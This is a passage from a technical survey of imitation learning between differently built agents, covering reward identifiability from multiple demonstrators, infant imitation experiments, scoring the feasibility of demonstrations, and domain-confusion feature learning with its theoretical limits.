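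for every state and action. The right-hand side is known, and the unknowns are the two values for each state. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two sets of dynamics (or the discount factors) differ enough, these equations fix the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into something a designer can check. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the matrix of coefficients on the left must have rank $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$, which means that the equations leave only one combination of values free. Two identical bodies fail this test, because adding any function to both $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves every equation as it was.

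The theory requires both demonstrators to have the same states, commands and reward, and the learner to know their dynamics and their policies in every state. The wheeled robot can meet these conditions if it can issue the command to climb but goes nowhere when it does. A hand and a gripper do not meet them until somebody has described their behaviour in shared terms. The assumption of a shared reward may not hold either, since Kim and colleagues point out that differently built humanoids need different rewards to walk. Measured dynamics also contain errors, and small errors can change the matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that the matrix has to clear.

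Where the conditions hold, the reward can often be recovered. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems, each with 18 states and 5 actions, and all passed the rank test. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward from two agents that differed only in how often their moves went in an unintended direction.

The reward cannot be fully recovered from any number of demonstrators if something in the environment, such as wind, changes regardless of what the agents do. A bonus for every moment of north wind would not change how an agent behaves, so observers cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward includes one. This hardly matters for imitation, because the bonus would not change the learner's behaviour either. The learner needs only a reward that works for its own body, and Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for this. Every reward that fits the two demonstrators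 will give the best policy in a third setting if and only if watching an expert in that setting would add no new information about the reward. In a windy grid of 400 states, four demonstrators with different wind patterns were enough, and a fifth added no information. The reward inferred from the four produced the right policy under a new wind pattern, although it was not the true reward.

A designer can also narrow the possible rewards in advance by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, random shocks prevented full recovery of the reward, but Rolland and colleagues recovered it exactly after restricting it to three features. Training a reward on video of several bodies relies on a similar intuition but usually lacks these guarantees.

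### What infants copy

Psychologists have tested whether young children separate aims from limits in this way. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do things such as pull apart a toy dumbbell, where the adult's hand slipped off each time. The study used five objects and four groups of ten children. Children who saw only failures completed 4.0 of the five intended acts on average, compared with 3.8 for those who saw the adult succeed, 1.2 for those who saw no demonstration, and 1.0 for those who saw the adult handle the objects in other ways. Unlike Viano's learner, which reproduced the demonstrator's failures, the children who saw only failures mostly did what the adult had been trying to do.

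In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers try to pull the dumbbell apart and slip. Afterwards, 60% of those who had watched the person managed to pull it apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that the children saw a goal in the person's movements, though he left open whether they also attributed a state of mind to the person. The result may not extend to all machines, since infants can identify the goals of a humanoid robot from 6.5 months, according to the review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (2024).

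A simpler possible explanation for the success after failed attempts is that some of Meltzoff's children learned more about the objects than about the adult's aims. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, added displays that showed what the objects could do, or just placed the parts close together, without any clear sign of an intention. Over the full 20 seconds they gave each infant, these displays led to as many completed acts as the failed attempts did.

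An experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) is a closer parallel to the ramp. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. In one group her hands were free, and in the other she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants in the first group used their own heads, compared with 21% in the second. The researchers argued that infants took the head-touch as worth copying only when the adult could have used her hands and did not. Holding the blanket limited the adult's options as wheels limit a robot's, so her using her head was no evidence that it worked better than using her hands.

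Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and got similar figures, 71% and 29%. But they suspected that the blanket had merely distracted the infants. In a new condition, the adult wrapped herself in it at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball without using her hands. Of the 15 infants in this condition, 11 copied the head-touch. On the original account, few should have, because they had more time to notice that her hands were busy. A converse test, which used red smiley faces to distract infants while the adult's hands were free, was inconclusive.

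Paulus and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy a movement more readily when it matches one of their own. When infants lean forward, they steady themselves with their hands on the table, and the adult did the same only when her hands were free. Beisert and colleagues object that this cannot account for the behavior of the infants in their study who had got used to the blanket. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that Paulus's results have other possible explanations.

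Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find the original effect. They tested 63 children in two studies, one in a laboratory and one at home or in day care. Half the children in the first study and 42% in the second copied the head-touch, with no significant difference between when the adult's hands were visible and when they were covered. However, the adult gave no sign of being cold, so the children had less reason to see the blanket as a constraint.

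## Handling demonstrations the learner cannot reproduce

A learner may correctly infer what the demonstrator wanted and still be unable to do what the demonstrator did. It can reproduce a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ only if it has some action $a$ for which $P_L(s'\mid s,a)>0$. Burnwal and colleagues point out that such an action may not exist when a robot's motors have different torque limits or friction from a person's muscles. A demonstration with such steps can still be useful, depending on what the learner cannot reproduce.

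In some cases, the exact motion is the only part of a demonstration that the learner cannot reproduce. In *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019) imagine a slow robot that watches a fast one drive through a maze. The slow robot cannot keep up, but it can follow the same path and get out.

For some demonstrations, the learner can achieve the same effect only with a different strategy. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who moves a plate by sliding their fingers underneath and picking it up. A gripper with two parallel jaws may do better to push the plate across the table.

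Finally, the effect itself may be out of reach, as it was for the chess bishop whose target square was the wrong colour.

Which case applies depends on what the designer chose to match. For example, if the match requires the plate to leave the table, pushing it no longer counts as reproducing the demonstration.

### Following the path without copying the actions

Liu and colleagues designed state alignment for learners like the slow robot in the maze. The method trains the learner to go through the same states as the demonstrator, without using the demonstrator's actions.

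1. A network trained on the demonstrations takes the learner's current state and proposes the next one. The researchers chose a type of network that gives nearly the same answer for neighbouring states, so a learner that has strayed slightly gets directed back to the path.
2. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the learner's own movements, works out which action leads to the proposed state.
3. Reinforcement learning refines the policy. The learner earns reward for visiting states that are common in the demonstrations, and pays a penalty for departing from the actions chosen in step 2.

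Without the penalty, the reward in step 3 would not make the robot run faster, because a robot that runs 10 strides visits much the same states as one that runs 100 in the same time.

The researchers tested state alignment on a simulated four-legged "ant" with an altered body. When the learner was twice as dense as the demonstrator, state alignment scored 5,608 and behavioural cloning 551. With front legs a quarter shorter, the scores were 3,306 and 1,042. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's and rewards the learner when the classifier is wrong, scored below zero in both tests. But when the ant was one-tenth as dense, behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, did better than state alignment, scoring 4,937 to 4,335.

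The method also worked between very different bodies. An ant learned to cross a maze from demonstrations by a sliding point, matching only the point's position, and succeeded 80% of the time.

### Scoring a whole demonstration

Following the demonstrated states as closely as possible can be harmful if the learner cannot take the same path. Suppose an arm with seven working joints puts a book on a shelf, sometimes reaching over the books already there and sometimes going around them. A learner with three working joints can move only in a single plane, so it can go over the books but not around them. If it tries to follow both kinds of path, it may hit the books.

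Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that proved the identifiability results, use this example in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*. Their method measures how closely the learner could follow each demonstration and has the learner imitate the easier ones more often.

1. For each demonstrator, the researchers set up an auxiliary decision process called a feasibility MDP, or f-MDP. It has the learner's states, actions and dynamics. Each attempt begins where a demonstration begins, and the reward at each moment is minus the distance between the learner's state and the demonstrated state at that moment.
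2. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for this process, which amounts to the learner's best attempt to follow the demonstrations.
3. The remaining deviation determines the score of each demonstration $\xi$:

$$w(\xi)=\exp\left(\frac{-\sum_t \gamma_f^{\,t}\,\lVert s_t-s^D_t\rVert - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

4. The final imitation algorithm, a version of GAIL that uses only states, samples steps from the demonstrations in proportion to these scores.

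Here $s_t$ is the learner's state and $s^D_t$ the demonstrator's. The constant $C$ is usually the highest total reward on any demonstration, so the easiest one to follow scores 1, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. If the discounted deviations for three demonstrations are 1, 2 and 9, and $\sigma$ is 2, their scores are 1, 0.61 and 0.02, and the learner almost ignores the last one. Because the scores are relative, the easiest demonstration to follow scores 1 even if the learner cannot reproduce any of them.

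The discount factor $\gamma_f$, which the researchers set to 0.9, reduces the effect of accumulating errors. Once the learner has left the path, it tends to drift further away, so without discounting, every infeasible demonstration would score about equally badly. But with discounting, a deviation at step 50 counts less than one-hundredth as much as the same deviation at step 1. An impossible movement near the end of a long demonstration may hardly lower its score, while one near the start can rule out everything that follows.

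Cao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies, each with four demonstrators. In the main tests, two demonstrators supplied 25 or 50 demonstrations each. The other two, which were mostly much less like the learner, supplied 500 each. The researchers chose this mix so that imitating everything would work badly, which favours any method that can select which demonstrations to imitate. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

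| Simulated body | What differed | GAIL | State alignment | Earlier feasibility score | f-MDP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Joint limits | 31 | −3 | 48 | 74 |
| Two-legged walker | Foot friction | 261 | 19 | 227 | 3,144 |
| Half-cheetah | Joint strength | 2,444 | −603 | 2,594 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | Gravity | 3,010 | −7 | 1,916 | 3,330 |

The earlier feasibility score relied on an inverse dynamics model, which can be hard to learn accurately. The f-MDP's advantage over it was not statistically significant for the swimmer or the half-cheetah. State alignment came last every time, although it had done well in Liu and colleagues' tests. Cao and colleagues attribute this to how strictly it follows the demonstrated states, most of which came from unsuitable demonstrators. So state alignment is a good choice when the learner can follow the demonstrated paths, but not when many of them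 are impossible for it.

A method that learns a mapping between the two agents scored only 5 on the swimmer, probably because such methods assume that a correspondence exists, which is not guaranteed here.

On a real arm with three working joints, the f-MDP method placed the book significantly more often than the alternatives. It had 43 demonstrations from the seven-joint arm and five from the three-joint arm, so it did not learn entirely from another body. Scoring also cannot make up for a lack of usable data. The trained swimmer earned 75 on average while its demonstrators earned 106, and the researchers suggest that it may have had too few feasible demonstrations.

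### Scoring each moment

Scoring the feasibility of each moment in a demonstration can help keep the usable parts and show a person which part of a movement to change. FABCO, the system in Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara's *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), does both. The demonstrator holds a device shaped like the robot's gripper while cameras track its position and orientation.

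FABCO relies on two models of the robot, trained on recordings of the robot following random paths. An inverse model estimates which command would take the gripper from one recorded pose to the next. A forward model then predicts where that command would actually take it. If the robot can make the movement, the prediction should agree with the recording. If a person moves the device 5 cm in a time step and the robot can manage only 2 cm, the prediction should fall about 3 cm short. With $p_{t+1,d}$ for the recorded pose, $\tilde p_{t+1,d}$ for the predicted one and $d$ running over three position and three orientation components, the score is

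$$f_t=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d}\exp\left(-\frac{|\tilde p_{t+1,d}-p_{t+1,d}|}{\sigma_f}\right)$$

where $\sigma_f$ again sets how quickly the score falls. The handle vibrates during the movement when the score is low, and afterwards a screen shows the path coloured by score. In training, the weights are all-or-nothing. The system ignores moments that score below 0.7 and drops the whole demonstration if it contains ten or more such moments in a row.

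Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks, moving a peg from one vial to another around an obstacle and tracing a circle on a table. They worked first without feedback and then with one of three kinds of feedback. The researchers trained a policy on each person's data and ran it on the robot.

| Feedback to the demonstrator | Robot's success with the peg | Robot's success with the circle |
|---|---|---|
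| Vibration and screen | 90% | 88% |
| Screen only | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration only | 66% | 80% |
| None | 0% | 26.7% |

Vibration was more useful for the circle than for the peg. On the circle, the main problem was that people moved too fast, which they could correct immediately. On the peg task, demonstrations with vibration alone were the most feasible, but they also varied more from one attempt to the next, which probably made them harder to learn from. People who had only vibration reported more effort and frustration when tracing the circle.

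The policies trained without feedback also lacked the feasibility weights, so the table does not show whether the feedback or the weights helped, but a further test does. The weights hardly mattered with all the demonstrations from people who had both kinds of feedback. Success was 90% with the weights and 88% without on the peg, and 88% either way on the circle. With only the first half of each person's demonstrations, the weights raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg and from 36% to 64% on the circle. Better demonstrations therefore account for most of the gain, and the weights help while people are still learning. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since everyone worked without feedback first.

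FABCO needs extensive recordings of the robot before anyone can start demonstrating. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni et al., 2026) avoids this by judging feasibility from what the robot does while it learns. The method trains a network to reconstruct the robot's own movements. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated movement badly, the robot has probably done nothing like it, so the method gives that movement a low weight.

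In one test, a moving point with a speed limit learned from demonstrations, half of which were too fast for it to copy. It reached its goal in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for the same algorithm without weights. In a second test, a real four-legged robot had to walk to an object and pick it up. It succeeded in 70–80% of trials with weights and 10–20% without them, based on ten trials per setting.

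Early in training, almost everything is unfamiliar to the robot, so even feasible demonstrations get low weights. In the test with the moving point, their average weight was 0.14 after 100 rounds of training and 0.92 after 3,000. Takebayashi and colleagues relax the thresholds over time to let more demonstrations in, but the weight of the infeasible ones also rose, from 0.02 to 0.14. Their method also does not account for obstacles, terrain or contact, so it cannot detect when something in the way makes an otherwise easy movement impossible.

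### Keeping the outline of a motion

A learner that needs a different strategy may still benefit from the rough path of the human's movement. The hand that picks up the plate shows where to approach it and where it should go, even if the gripper has to push it instead. X-Diffusion extracts this information with a diffusion policy, which uses a network trained to remove noise added to recorded actions. The policy generates a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps.

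Pace and colleagues first convert the human hand's motion into gripper poses, then train a classifier to tell noisy human actions from noisy robot actions. With a little noise the difference is often obvious, but with enough noise it disappears. For each human action sequence $A$, they find the lowest noise level at which the classifier considers a robot at least as likely as a human:

$$k^*(A)=\min\{k : c(k,A^k,s)\ge 0.5\}$$

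Here $A^k$ is the sequence after $k$ steps of added noise, and $c$ is the classifier's estimated probability that a robot produced it in state $s$. The policy trains on the human sequence only at noise level $k^*$ and above, and on robot data at every level. If a person picks up a pan from above, as the robot does, $k^*$ is low and the policy can learn fine details from the person. If the person grasps it from the side, which this robot cannot copy, $k^*$ is high and the policy learns only the general direction.

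The researchers tested this on five tasks, with 5 robot and 100 human demonstrations for each. X-Diffusion improved success by 16% on average over other methods of learning from the human data. For comparison, they replayed the human motions on the robot and removed the roughly half that failed. Training on the rest worked better than training on everything, but X-Diffusion beat both on all five tasks. The size of this gain is uncertain because each task had only ten trials, but the gain suggests that the discarded demonstrations contained something useful.

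The classifier measures how closely a motion resembles the robot's own data, not whether the robot can perform it. It may classify a motion the robot could easily make as human if none of the five robot demonstrations contained anything similar.

*Imitating What Works* (2026) extracts the object's path from the video and ignores the human grasp. It then tries different robot grasps with that path in simulation and keeps the combinations that work. This suits tasks where the object's path matters and the grasp does not, but it cannot help if no available grasp lets the robot follow the path.

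### When the body lacks the parts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Learning to Communicate through Projected Visual Abstractions*, studied what happens when a robot cannot reproduce even the effect of a demonstration. They built a robot hand with 21 degrees of freedom and a soft skin that stops light leaking between the fingers, and had it cast shadows to match target silhouettes. Of the 61 targets, 26 were sign-language gestures that suit the hand's shape. Nineteen were animal shadows made by human hands, whose fingers are thinner than the robot's. The remaining 16 came from videos of a real wolf and a real raven, whose jaws, ears and wings have no counterpart in a hand.

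Mismatch is the share of the two silhouettes' combined area that only one of them covers. In simulation, it averaged 0.144 over all 61 targets and 0.195 over the 35 animal images. These averages do not separate the real animals from the hand shadows, so they do not show how much of the mismatch is due to missing parts. Shapes with disconnected pieces or extreme proportions remained difficult.

Since the hand could not match everything, the researchers had to decide what mattered most. When they gave extra weight to moving parts and enclosed gaps such as eyes, the mismatch in those regions fell from 0.162 to 0.063, but the overall mismatch rose to 0.257. Movement required a further compromise, because different fingers might form the edge of the raven's wing in consecutive images, and the hand would then have to rearrange itself in between. Starting each search from the previous pose and penalising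 large changes, together with the extra weight on details, raised the share of acceptable transitions from 10 of 29 to 25 of 29, but the overall mismatch rose to 0.292.

These compromises work for shadows because people can recognise a wolf from a rough outline, but they would not work for a task such as turning a key, where a partial effect may be useless.

### Discarding, down-weighting, repairing or asking again

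A designer with an infeasible demonstration has four main options, and each has a characteristic way of going wrong.

| Response | Main risk | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | Losing the only examples of a hard step | Few examples of that step remain |
| Reduce its weight | Treating an unfamiliar motion as an impossible one | A motion that replays successfully keeps a low weight |
| Repair the motion | Losing the effect or breaking another limit | The object ends up somewhere else in simulation |
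| Ask for a new one | Getting feasible motions that are harder to learn from | Attempts become slower or more varied |

Discarding such demonstrations is simple and still common. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) uses demonstrations recorded with handheld grippers and drops an entire recording if a single frame breaks the robot's joint limits. It also drops any recording in which speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds the dataset's 99th percentile. That rule always catches the most extreme 1% of values, whether or not the robot could follow them. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *FeasibleCap* that fast motions such as tossing often fail on replay but matter most for a robust policy. A strict filter could therefore leave a robot with many examples of picking up a ball and none of throwing it. Before training, a designer should check how well the remaining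 recordings cover each step of the task, not just how many there are.

Down-weighting demonstrations avoids an all-or-nothing choice between keeping and discarding each one, but it still depends on the feasibility score. If every example of a step is infeasible, reweighting the examples will not show the robot how to do that step.

Repair can recover such a step if a small change makes it possible. When Yan and colleagues chose hand poses by shadow alone, 39% of the poses had collisions. A local search in a physics simulator removed the collisions and also reduced the total error by a third, so repair does not always worsen the match. But repairing one part of the body can cause a problem in another. *DexEngine* (2026), which converts human handling of objects into motion for a two-armed robot, notes that correcting the hands first can put the wrists where the arms cannot follow. It aims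 to keep the objects close to their demonstrated positions while respecting the robot's joint limits, which guards against a repair that produces a smooth motion but drops the object. For humanoid robots, *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) first discards human motions with excessive jerk, poor balance or poor foot contact, then repairs the rest using a physics engine.

Asking for a new demonstration works best while the person is still there. With FeasibleCap, a phone mounted on the handheld gripper checks 60 times a second whether the robot could reach the current pose, move its joints fast enough and avoid hitting itself. The phone warns the person by vibrating and by showing a virtual arm that turns yellow near these limits and red beyond them. The feedback improved replay success, most of all for tossing. Yin and colleagues also cite ARMADA, a headset system whose replay success was 71.1% with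 feedback and 1.3% without it. However, FeasibleCap does not check contact forces, and Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback shows people where a motion is infeasible but not how to correct it.

If several demonstrators are available, feasibility scores can also help decide whom to ask. Cao and colleagues tried this with the swimmer, requesting more demonstrations from demonstrators whose earlier ones had scored well. The resulting policy did better than the one they got by asking everyone equally, but the difference was not statistically significant.

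## Training features that do not reveal who is acting

Even after the designer sets aside every demonstration the gripper cannot reproduce, the remaining videos show a hand filmed from across the table, while the gripper's own camera shows metal jaws. GAIL rewards the learner when a classifier mistakes its behavior for the demonstrator's. It fails here because, as Stadie and colleagues explain, the classifier quickly learns to rely on the differences between the two settings.

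The formula for an ideal classifier shows the consequence. In the form Burnwal and colleagues give, but with images $o$ in place of states and actions, its output is

$$c^*(o)=\frac{\mu_D(o)}{\mu_D(o)+\mu_L(o)}$$

where $\mu_D(o)$ is how often the image occurs in the demonstrations and $\mu_L(o)$ how often it occurs in the learner's attempts. No image of the gripper ever occurs in the videos of the hand, so $\mu_D(o)$ is zero for all of them. The classifier's output is then zero whether the cup holds five pens or none, and the learner has no reward to improve on.

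Stadie and colleagues responded with domain confusion, a technique from image recognition. It trains the features the classifier uses so that a second classifier cannot tell from them which domain an image came from.

### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The algorithm uses three networks. A feature extractor $\phi$ turns each camera image $o_t$ into a list of numbers, $z_t=\phi(o_t)$. An expert classifier $q$ uses these numbers to estimate whether the behaviour is skilled, and a domain classifier $h$ uses them to estimate whether the image came from the demonstrator's domain or the learner's.

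The expert classifier receives the features of two frames, the current one and the one four frames later. A single image of a point far from its target might show a bad policy or just an unlucky start, but two images show whether the point is getting closer. For each pair of frames, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}\big(q(z_t,z_{t+4}),\,c\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(G(z_t)),\,d\big)$$

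The label $c$ records whether the run was skilled, and $d$ records its domain. CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the domain term.

The function $G$ performs gradient reversal. A neural network learns by passing corrections backwards from its output, and each layer is adjusted to reduce the error. $G$ leaves the features unchanged on the way forward but flips the sign of the corrections on the way back. The domain classifier therefore gets better at recognising the domain, while the extractor changes the features to make this harder. The classifier's cross-entropy is 0.01 if it gives the correct domain a probability of 99%, and 0.69 if it gives each of two domains 50%. Training the extractor pushes the cross-entropy towards 0.69.

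The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. The designer records image sequences in the demonstrator's domain, some from a skilled agent and some from an unskilled one.
2. The learner acts with its current policy. Its images join the collection with the labels "unskilled" and "learner's domain".
3. The program shuffles the sequences and updates all three networks to reduce the loss.
4. The learner acts again. Its reward at each moment is the expert classifier's estimate that the two frames came from a skilled run. Trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, then improves the policy.
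5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The method depends on the unskilled recordings in step 1. Without them, every image from the demonstrator's domain would show skill and no image from the learner's would, so the skill and domain labels would coincide. The expert classifier would then need the same information that the domain term removes. In the pen example, the designer would need videos of a hand failing to fill the cup, filmed from the same position as the successes.

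### The experiments of 2017

Stadie and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on images of 50 by 50 pixels. The tasks were to move a point to a target, reach a target with a two-jointed arm, and keep a pendulum upright. In the point and arm tasks, the camera angle differed by about 40 degrees between demonstrator and learner, and the target was a different colour. The arm's segments also differed in length, and the change in camera angle turned about 30% of the arm task's mostly grey background black. In the pendulum task, only the colour of the pole differed.

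The learner found reasonable policies for all three tasks, although training was unstable at first. Domain confusion was essential to strong performance on every task, but the look-ahead helped only slightly. No single look-ahead length was best in every case, but four frames worked well in all of them. A learner that received demonstrations from its own viewpoint did better, though the third-person learner remained competitive. A policy failed when it was trained from one viewpoint and used from the other without adaptation.

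When the weight $\lambda$ was too low, the features still revealed the domain and learning was slower. Setting it too high made training destroy information so quickly that the expert classifier could not recover an accurate reward.

The point's final reward fell roughly linearly as the difference in camera angle grew, while the arm's results were more erratic. When the researchers moved the pendulum's camera as well, the method failed. They attributed this to the lack of a target, which left too little information in features that had to look the same from both angles. Both views show whether an arm is touching its target, but how far a pole appears to lean can depend on the camera's position.

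### Why complete confusion forces mistakes

A theorem helps explain why too much domain confusion is harmful. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, studied classifiers that have to work in two domains from the same features. Let $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_L$ be the shares of frames that such a classifier labels wrongly in the demonstrator's domain and the learner's. Then

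$$\varepsilon_D+\varepsilon_L\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_D,Y_L)-d_{JS}(Z_D,Z_L)\Big)^2$$

provided the first distance is at least as large as the second. $Y$ stands for the true labels in each domain and $Z$ for the features. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. The bound holds because a classifier's outputs cannot differ more between the domains than the features it works from. If the true labels differ more than that, some of the outputs must be wrong.

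Suppose that half the frames in the demonstrator's domain are expert-like, because the designer mixed successes and failures equally, but only 5% of the learner's frames are. The average share is 27.5%. The squared distance between the labels is the entropy of that average minus the average of the two entropies:

$$d_{JS}^2(Y_D,Y_L)=H(0.275)-\tfrac12\big[H(0.5)+H(0.05)\big]\approx 0.849-0.643\approx 0.205 \text{ bits}$$

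If the features are fully invariant, meaning they have the same distribution in both domains, the second distance is zero and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.10.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not always tight, and a direct count gives a higher figure here. With fully invariant features, the classifier must label the same share of frames expert-like in both domains. If it labels all the demonstrator's frames correctly, that share is 50%. It then also labels half the learner's frames expert-like when only 5% are, so it mislabels at least 45% of them. A different share can shift errors between the domains, but the two error rates cannot sum to less than 0.45. In practice, the learner would collect reward for frames in which it has achieved nothing.

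The shares are likely to differ most at the start of training, when the learner is still clumsy. They can also differ permanently because the two bodies do the task differently. A hand that scoops up all five pens produces hardly any frames with two pens in the cup, while a gripper that makes five trips produces many. Features that encode the number of pens therefore help to reveal who is acting, so the domain classifier pushes the extractor to discard that information.

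Equal shares are not enough either. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which one domain covers the numbers from −1 to 0, with the upper half labelled 1, and the other covers 1 to 2, with the lower half labelled 1. Shifting both onto the range from 0 to 1 aligns them perfectly but gives every point opposite labels in the two domains, so whichever label a classifier assigns to a point is wrong in one of them. Similarly, features could match the gripper's empty cup with the hand's full one, and the domain classifier would still do no better than chance.

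The same paper tested gradient reversal on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits that differed in the proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the training collection kept rising. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that learn invariant features and minimize training error "fundamentally flawed" when the proportions of each label differ between collections.

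Stadie and colleagues aimed for full invariance, but their loss only penalises domain information, so some can remain. A designer could also reduce the conflict by choosing how many failed runs to include, so that the share of expert-like frames in the demonstrator's data stays close to the share in the learner's.

### Letting some information through

If the features must carry some information about the domain, the designer can limit the amount. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) did this with an algorithm called DisentanGAIL. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. With equal numbers of frames from each domain, one bit would identify the domain every time. In the example with shares of 50% and 5%, the label "expert-like" alone reveals 0.205 bits, so accurate features must reveal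 at least that much.

DisentanGAIL limits how much information the features can carry about the domain. The limit is 0.99 bits on the demonstrations and the learner's recent attempts, so the classifier cannot rely on the domain alone and must also use signs of progress. The limit is 0.001 bits on recordings in which neither agent is attempting the task, such as random movements. Progress should be about equal in these recordings, so almost any difference between the two agents' recordings is irrelevant to the task. These recordings also replace the deliberate failures that Stadie's method needs.

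Another network estimates how much information the features contain about the domain. The program multiplies the penalty by 1.5 if the estimate exceeds the first limit and divides it by 1.5 if the estimate drops below half that limit. The extractor can sometimes encode the domain in a way the estimator has not yet learned to detect, which Cetin and Celiktutan call domain information disguising. To make this harder, they train two estimators and use the higher estimate.

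They tested the algorithm on pairs of simulated bodies that differed in structure, such as an extra joint, fixed feet or segment length, as well as in colour or camera angle. In the table, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the demonstrator.

| Task | Stadie's original method | DisentanGAIL's networks, no safeguard | DisentanGAIL's networks, domain confusion | DisentanGAIL's networks, information limits |
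|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Pushing arm | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Striking arm | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Much of the improvement over Stadie's method came from better networks and a better reinforcement learning algorithm, since domain confusion also scored far higher with them. The limits still raised scores by between 0.13 and 0.37. When Cetin and Celiktutan tightened the first limit from 0.99 to 0.01 bits, the reaching arm's score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and the pendulum's from 0.92 to 0.63. The features also carried less information about the true reward, as expected from the theorem.

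### Choosing the relevant features first

Another approach is to choose which features matter before comparing the two agents. *Learn what matters* (Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques, 2022) selects them from the demonstrations alone. Its algorithm, UDIL, works with lists of positions, angles and speeds rather than images.

1. The program collects real transitions, each a demonstrated state followed by the next one. It also makes false transitions by pairing demonstrated states at random.
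2. For each entry in the list, it measures how much the two values in a transition reveal about whether the transition is real. It keeps the most informative entries.
3. It trains the learner's policy together with a mapping from the learner's states to those entries, so that a discriminator cannot tell the learner's transitions from the demonstrator's.

A flexible enough mapping could make any behaviour look like the demonstrator's. To prevent this, UDIL applies the same mapping at every time step and has the discriminator classify transitions rather than single states. When Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the discriminator only single states, performance dropped so much that they considered using transitions essential.

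For simulated walking bodies, the method selected the torso's forward position first and its height second, without access to the reward. A one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker then travelled about half as far as they did when trained on their true rewards. The half-cheetah, a running body seen from the side, covered only about 13% of the expert distance.

The number of features also affected how the agents moved. With three, both the hopper and the half-cheetah lay on the floor and pushed themselves forward. With more, they lifted their bodies and moved more like the demonstrator, but generally travelled less far. Choosing how many features to keep therefore also means choosing between matching the demonstrator's effects and matching its movements. Franzmeyer and colleagues warn that this number may be hard to set in complex domains and that applying the method to images would need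 further work.

### Larger differences between bodies

Domain confusion works less well when the two bodies have little in common. In *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that distinguished domains from tasks, compared several methods on 14 transfers between simulated bodies. Their method, DIFF-IL, aligns single frames first, then sequences of four.

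DIFF-IL also guards against losing information. For each domain, a network learns to rebuild the original image from the features. If the other domain's network turns the features into an image instead, the extractor is trained to recover the same features from that image. Another classifier learns to score later frames of a successful demonstration higher, from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the end, so that the reward reflects progress.

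DIFF-IL scored highest on 12 of the 14 transfers and tied on another. When a half-cheetah learned from a two-legged walker, its return, based on forward speed, was 4.54 with DIFF-IL, 1.38 with Stadie's method and 0.06 with DisentanGAIL. Stadie's method stayed near zero on the other five transfers between walking bodies. The researchers tuned two of DIFF-IL's settings separately for each environment, which may have widened its lead.

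DisentanGAIL scored only 27 when a single pendulum learned from a double one, while DIFF-IL scored 1,000. This conflicts with earlier results from Cetin and Celiktutan, who reported that DisentanGAIL scored close to the demonstrator across similar pairs of learner and demonstrator. Part of the difference may be that they reported the best result so far in each run, whereas the newer paper averages the last ten episodes.

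### Gradient reversal in large robot models

Since 2025, researchers have added gradient reversal to large models trained on both human and robot data. These models learn to predict recorded actions in a format that both bodies share, instead of using the expert classifier's output as a reward. The domain loss only influences the features.

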